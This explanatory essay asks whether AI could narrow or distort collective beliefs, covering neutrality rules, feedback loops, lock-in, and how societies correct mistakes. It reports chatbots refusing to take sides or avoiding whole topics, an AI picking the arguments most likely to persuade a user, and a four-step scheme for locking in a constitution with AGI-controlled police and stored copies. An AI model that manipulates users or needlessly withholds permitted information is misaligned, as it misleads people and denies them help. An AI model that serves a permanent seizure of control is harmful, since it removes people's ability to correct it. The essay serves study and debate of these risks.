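The best-known American rule is the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral, meaning that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. The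 order doesn't cover chatbots sold to the public, although a company may prefer to train one model for both markets.

China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services openly favour one outlook by requiring the services to uphold "core socialist values". The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques but has no general requirement of political neutrality.

The case for a neutrality rule is that people can't easily notice a slant they didn't ask for. GPT-4o's default history summaries were accurate but still moved readers' opinions slightly. A government that relies on a slanted model could spread that slant through thousands of official documents.

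A neutrality rule can narrow what an AI tells people, because refusing to answer is often the easiest way to avoid complaints. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83 per cent of its answers when Triedman and Shmatikov gave it no arguments. Not taking a side needn't do harm if the chatbot still explains the arguments, but a cautious company might have its chatbot avoid the whole subject, as the America.gov chatbot did with past elections.

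Balancing two parties' views can also leave out other views. If one party supports prison mainly as punishment and the other as a way to reform offenders, a chatbot could give each equal space and never mention deterrence or public safety. By the measure used earlier, its answer would have 1 bit of range, instead of the 2 bits it would have if it covered all four purposes equally. On a factual question, equal space can make a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one.

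Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral. The American order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and critics can reasonably ask why a neutral rule singles out one side's ideas. A future government could choose a different example, and developers might then retrain their models after each election.

A disclosure rule would avoid some of these problems. The American order already lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by publishing documents such as a model's instructions and test results. A government could go further and require companies to publish how their models answer a standard set of disputed questions, including questions chosen by small parties and minority groups. Users could then see a product's slant without officials deciding which answers are acceptable. Few people would read the results, so the rule would depend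 on journalists and researchers using them.

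## Would narrowed beliefs correct themselves, or could they shape the long-term future?

A company can retrain a slanted chatbot and a government can repeal a bad rule, but only if enough people notice the problem and want to fix it. People have recovered from many false orthodoxies. AI could make recovery easier, because it can check claims with little effort, or harder, because people may rely on a faulty AI to find its own errors.

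### How small differences could compound

Forethought argues that AI could make people's collective reasoning much better or much worse than it has ever been, and that a lot depends on how things start. The argument has four steps:

1. People who reason well and have good information are better at choosing tools that improve their reasoning. People who reason badly are worse at it, so an early difference can grow.
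2. AI adds feedback loops of its own. Later models learn from the accurate or inaccurate output of earlier ones, and the first AI systems people use shape what they expect and buy.
3. AI weakens two things that used to limit such loops. A propagandist once needed many willing helpers, and AI can replace them. Institutions do adapt to new kinds of deception, but at human speed.
4. Reasoning could therefore go a long way in one direction before anything stops it.

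Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as cases where good reasoning reinforced itself. It also gives examples of bad reasoning reinforcing itself, such as cults that have members cut contact with relatives who question the group.

Errors compound only if a feedback loop adds them faster than they are corrected. Suppose bad tools add 10 per cent to a society's errors every year, while teachers, journalists and courts remove 15 per cent. The errors shrink by 5 per cent a year and halve in about 14 years. If correction drops to 5 per cent, the errors grow by 5 per cent a year and double in about 14 years. A fairly small change can reverse the trend, much as a small change in trust did in the mathematical lock-in model.

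The claim that AI weakens the old limits is the most doubtful part of the argument, because the same tools that may spare a propagandist from hiring a thousand writers also spare critics from hiring a thousand fact-checkers. A reader commenting on the article *AI for Epistemics: the Good, the Bad and the Ugly* similarly argues that most of the work in collective reasoning is checking, such as tracing where a claim came from and gathering the best arguments against it. AI could do far more of this than people ever have.

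Making claims easier to check helps only people who want to know the answer. According to the same comment, people who feel threatened often say and believe whatever ties them to their allies. Someone also has to pay for the tools. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects AI to do more and more of the work of building them, so anyone willing to devote enough computing power could have strong ones quickly.

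### Forethought's two futures

In the first future that Forethought sketches, checking information is easy and deceiving people is hard, so people benefit from being honest. Anyone can use knowledge that only specialists used to have, and governments make subtler decisions much faster. The future is still uncertain, and some people have better tools than others.

In the second scenario, persuasive, low-quality AI content becomes so common that people can no longer work out what is going on. They withdraw into bubbles run by their own AI systems and rarely encounter an outside view. Companies and countries with a lot of computing power distract the public from inconvenient facts. But the AI systems these elites use learn from the same unreliable information, so the elites gradually lose track of the truth too. Forethought also considers a version in which the elites keep good information for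 themselves and keep everyone else misinformed. It doesn't know which version is more likely or more worrying.

The first future widens what each person can understand, but it could make people either more or less alike. The second narrows each person's worldview and fragments the population.

Forethought admits that the loop may push more strongly towards the bad outcome. Colleagues tend to drift into similar bubbles, so an institution could end up with a distorted picture of the world without adopting a harmful tool, and regulators could be too slow to stop it. In Forethought's example of improvement, by contrast, tools that show where a claim came from would help even if deceivers adapted quickly, because origins are hard to fake. Slow adaptation therefore worsens the bad case but does little to help the good one. Forethought says it has not explored this in depth, and two simple sketches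 are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Harms that could feed one another

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on three ways AI could damage collective reasoning: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. The 30 researchers who wrote it include Thomas Costello and Kobi Hackenburg, whose experiments showed that AI can both correct false beliefs and spread them.

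They argue that the three probably amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped working things out for himself has little to test a persuasive claim against. If he accepts a false claim and repeats it online, later models may learn it and present it as common knowledge to the next person who asks. Each of these steps has some experimental support, but most experiments have tested only one step at a time, so the strength of the combined effect is still an inference.

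Yang and colleagues say that feedback loops already drive homogenisation but only "may potentially" lead to fragmentation. There is good evidence of homogenisation in writing style and creative work, but weaker evidence of it in beliefs.

Fragmentation is an older worry. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warned that if many groups used powerful persuasion tools, the world could splinter into "epistemic communities" with little dialogue between them. Some groups now have their own AI products, but most users still share a few general ones. Growing similarity need not lead to division, because the products that make people more alike also give them some common sources.

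### How a passing mistake could have permanent effects

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill described longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks people have today. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend a stronger version, that in many situations the most important feature of an action is its effect on the long-run future. Their premises are that an enormous number of people could live in the future and that the moral importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens.

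Most narrowed beliefs would probably fade, but a belief can have lasting effects if people hold it when they make a choice that nobody can later reverse. Forethought expects several such choices, including whether to give AI systems rights and how to divide up the resources of space. Suppose that a false consensus lasts from 2035 to 2055. It would have little lasting effect unless governments made a permanent decision in those years, such as signing an unbreakable treaty in 2050, which could affect people who have never heard of the consensus.

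In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that our lifetimes are fairly likely to include events that could easily go differently and that will predictably affect how good the future is for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. Past rulers couldn't reliably cause such lasting effects, because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't build institutions that would faithfully carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, might remove all three limits.

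MacAskill relies partly on "AGI and Lock-in", a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In his summary of their argument, a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or builds police and military AI systems that obey the constitution.
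3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that newer versions still have the same goals.

Lock-in through AGI requires that developers can reliably give it a complicated goal, that copying preserves the goal exactly, and that no outsider is strong enough to interfere. The first requirement is far from certain. Even if all three hold, that would make lock-in possible, but the people in charge would still have to want it.

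Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as a point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This is narrowing across the population of powerful actors only. Everyone else could hold as many views as before without affecting what happens.

MacAskill also describes an extreme narrowing within one person. If people could one day edit their own beliefs, a zealot might choose to become so certain of his religion that no evidence could ever change his mind. If such people lived for an extremely long time and kept power, their choice would affect everyone.

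### From ten years in power to a thousand

A group could achieve permanent control in stages. In MacAskill's example, a world government first secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The arithmetic shows how much the idea demands. Suppose that the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of these terms. After seven terms, or 1,270 years, the chance that it is still in power is:

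0.9⁷ ≈ 48 per cent

That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but the chance of still being in power keeps falling towards zero. Control has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk of losing power keeps shrinking from one term to the next. If that risk halves each term, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent.

MacAskill says the risk might shrink for reasons such as better forecasting, fewer new technologies to upset the existing order, and the absence of foreign rivals. He estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI taking control. This estimate is a personal judgement that he does not derive from the mechanisms he describes.

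It isn't always bad for beliefs to persist. Few people would object to a permanent end to slavery, and MacAskill points out that refusing to lock anything in might seem reckless to someone who fears a later fascist takeover. A constitution could also include a procedure for revising itself. Much would depend on how well people had examined their beliefs before writing it.

### Why people might choose badly even with helpful AI

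Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* gives a reason to doubt that people would examine their beliefs well. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses, since people developed them in a limited range of conditions. Even an AI that tries to help could quickly give people new powers, temptations and moral arguments that lead them to values they should have rejected.

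Suppose a woman asks an AI for the most convincing argument about what we owe to animals. The AI tries thousands of arguments and keeps the one she is most likely to accept. That argument may be the best one, or it may exploit a weakness in her thinking, and we can't tell which from her agreement.

The second problem Dai raises is deliberate manipulation, where he thinks attack is easier than defence. An AI can learn to manipulate people by measuring whether their opinions change. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, which is much harder to measure. Another comment on Forethought's article applies this reasoning more widely, arguing that AI is improving fastest in fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as mathematics, coding and persuasion, and much more slowly in philosophy and long-term strategy.

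Dai's argument rests on an analogy between people and image classifiers. The analogy is imperfect because people have adapted their morals to cities, printing and contraception, often with results that later generations approved of. They can also wait a week and ask a friend before accepting a new argument. The analogy is still a good reason not to treat a user's approval as proof that an AI has helped her think.

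### Should humanity stop and think first?

*What is existential security* quotes a three-part strategy that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make the risk of destroying its own future low and keep it low. It would then take time to work out what kind of future is best, a stage Ord calls the "long reflection", and only afterwards try to achieve that future.

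In making his case, Ord assumes that some choices are irreversible, that present moral views may be badly mistaken, and that humanity has plenty of time. If civilisation could last a billion years, a thousand years of thinking would take a millionth of that. He wants people to be confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step, but he doesn't ask them to settle every question before they do anything.

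Critics doubt that such a reflection is feasible or desirable. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing major changes during the reflection would take a powerful world government. MacAskill considers any such government a possible cause of lock-in because it would have no outside competitors. The institution that protects the reflection could therefore end up deciding its result. Delay also harms people who need the technologies it holds back. AI might do much of the thinking in far less time, but people would then have to trust conclusions they might be unable to check.

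A long discussion might not reach the right answer. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill believes the best possible future is a narrow target that humanity could very well miss. If most people entered the discussion with opinions taken from the same few AI systems, they would start with fewer ideas to compare.

Countries could keep part of the benefit without a world government by putting expiry dates on major AI treaties and letting different places try different rules. Each generation could then reconsider what the last one decided.

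### How false orthodoxies have ended

In 1948 the Soviet authorities endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theory that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings, and suppressed the teaching of genetics. His methods repeatedly disappointed farmers, but he kept his influence until the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, biologists abroad continued to study genetics. Soviet physicists could criticise Lysenko more safely than biologists because the state needed them for its weapons. He lost his influence soon after his protector, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power.

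Besides bad harvests, ending Lysenko's theory required outsiders who had kept the alternative alive, insiders who could speak, and a change of leader. A single AI used around the world could leave fewer outsiders, and AI surveillance could silence the insiders. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) adds that AI could make institutions worse at hearing and responding to the public. They might then fail to act on criticism even when people are free to make it.

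New generations also help correct beliefs. The physicist Max Planck suggested that a new scientific truth is accepted mainly because its opponents die. A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues provides some evidence for this. After 452 leading life scientists died early, researchers who had not worked with them published more in those scientists' fields. But people also change their minds. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in 2021, according to Gallup, and much of that rise came from people changing their views.

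If children learn from the same AI as their parents, a new generation may bring fewer new ideas. MacAskill goes further, suggesting that people may one day be able to choose their children's preferences. But today's AI models last a few years at most. An error can disappear when a company replaces a model, though it may return if the new model is trained on the old one's output.

### Which mistakes would people discover?

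Some false beliefs harm the people who hold them much more than others do, and that harm pushes people to correct them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that this pressure could weaken as people's beliefs matter less for their survival and success. A farmer who is wrong about his soil loses his crop, but if an AI runs the farm, he can be wrong about the soil all his life without being harmed.

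For a false belief to be corrected, it must also harm people who can change it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. That mistake harmed the accused but not most of the believers. Markets can fail to correct falsehoods for a similar reason. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that companies lose customers if their AI states obvious falsehoods, but may lose nothing from falsehoods that are hard to spot.

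| Belief | What could expose a mistake | Prospect of correction |
|---|---|---|
| These two drugs are safe together | Patients fall ill and doctors compare records | Good, if some doctors check without the AI |
| Longer sentences reduce crime | Comparisons between places with many other differences | Slow and incomplete |
| A certain disaster is very unlikely | The disaster happens | Poor, and perhaps too late |
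| Outsiders always lie about our group | Contact with outsiders whom members come to trust | Poor, if an AI explains away each example |
| Punishing criminals is good in itself | Arguments, and the experience of those affected | Uncertain, because no measurement settles it |

Rare disasters are especially hard to learn about. Suppose people put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Such a century would be about two and a half times as likely if their estimate were correct, so careful reasoners who saw one would become more confident in the wrong estimate.

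Survival doesn't reliably correct moral beliefs either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. A tribe that cared only about its own members might have done very well, but its success wouldn't make its values right.

People have corrected mistaken moral beliefs before, often because the people harmed by them could speak out. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and travelled around Britain promoting the book and arguing against the slave trade. People who will live in 500 years can't argue their own case today, and neither can animals. Mistakes about what we owe them could therefore last much longer, particularly if most people get their moral views from AI systems that give their interests little weight.

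MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* replies that they greatly underestimate how destabilising the change would be and how much work a good outcome would take. MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about medicine and engineering, where a more accurate AI soon produces visibly better results, but too hopeful about morality and the distant future.

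### If AI systems make the decisions

All of this assumes that people's beliefs affect what happens. Forethought expects more and more to depend on how AI systems reason, but leaves the subject out because AI reasoning might improve or decay in quite different ways from human reasoning. If AI systems were in charge, their reasoning could determine whether a society did well or badly, however thoughtful or confused its people were.

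*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an honest, well-calibrated AI might recognise that letting AI improve itself without control is too dangerous, and advise leaders against it. It also warns that developers have an incentive to train such concerns out of their models. The beliefs of developers and their critics would therefore still matter, at least while people decide how AI is trained.

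Handing over decisions could also remove one of the main ways people discover their own mistakes. Suppose a country lets an AI system decide how long each prisoner serves. Its citizens could still hold all four views about what prisons are for, but none would affect a sentence. To correct the system, they would need to know which purposes its sentences reflected, be able to argue about them, and still have the power to change it.
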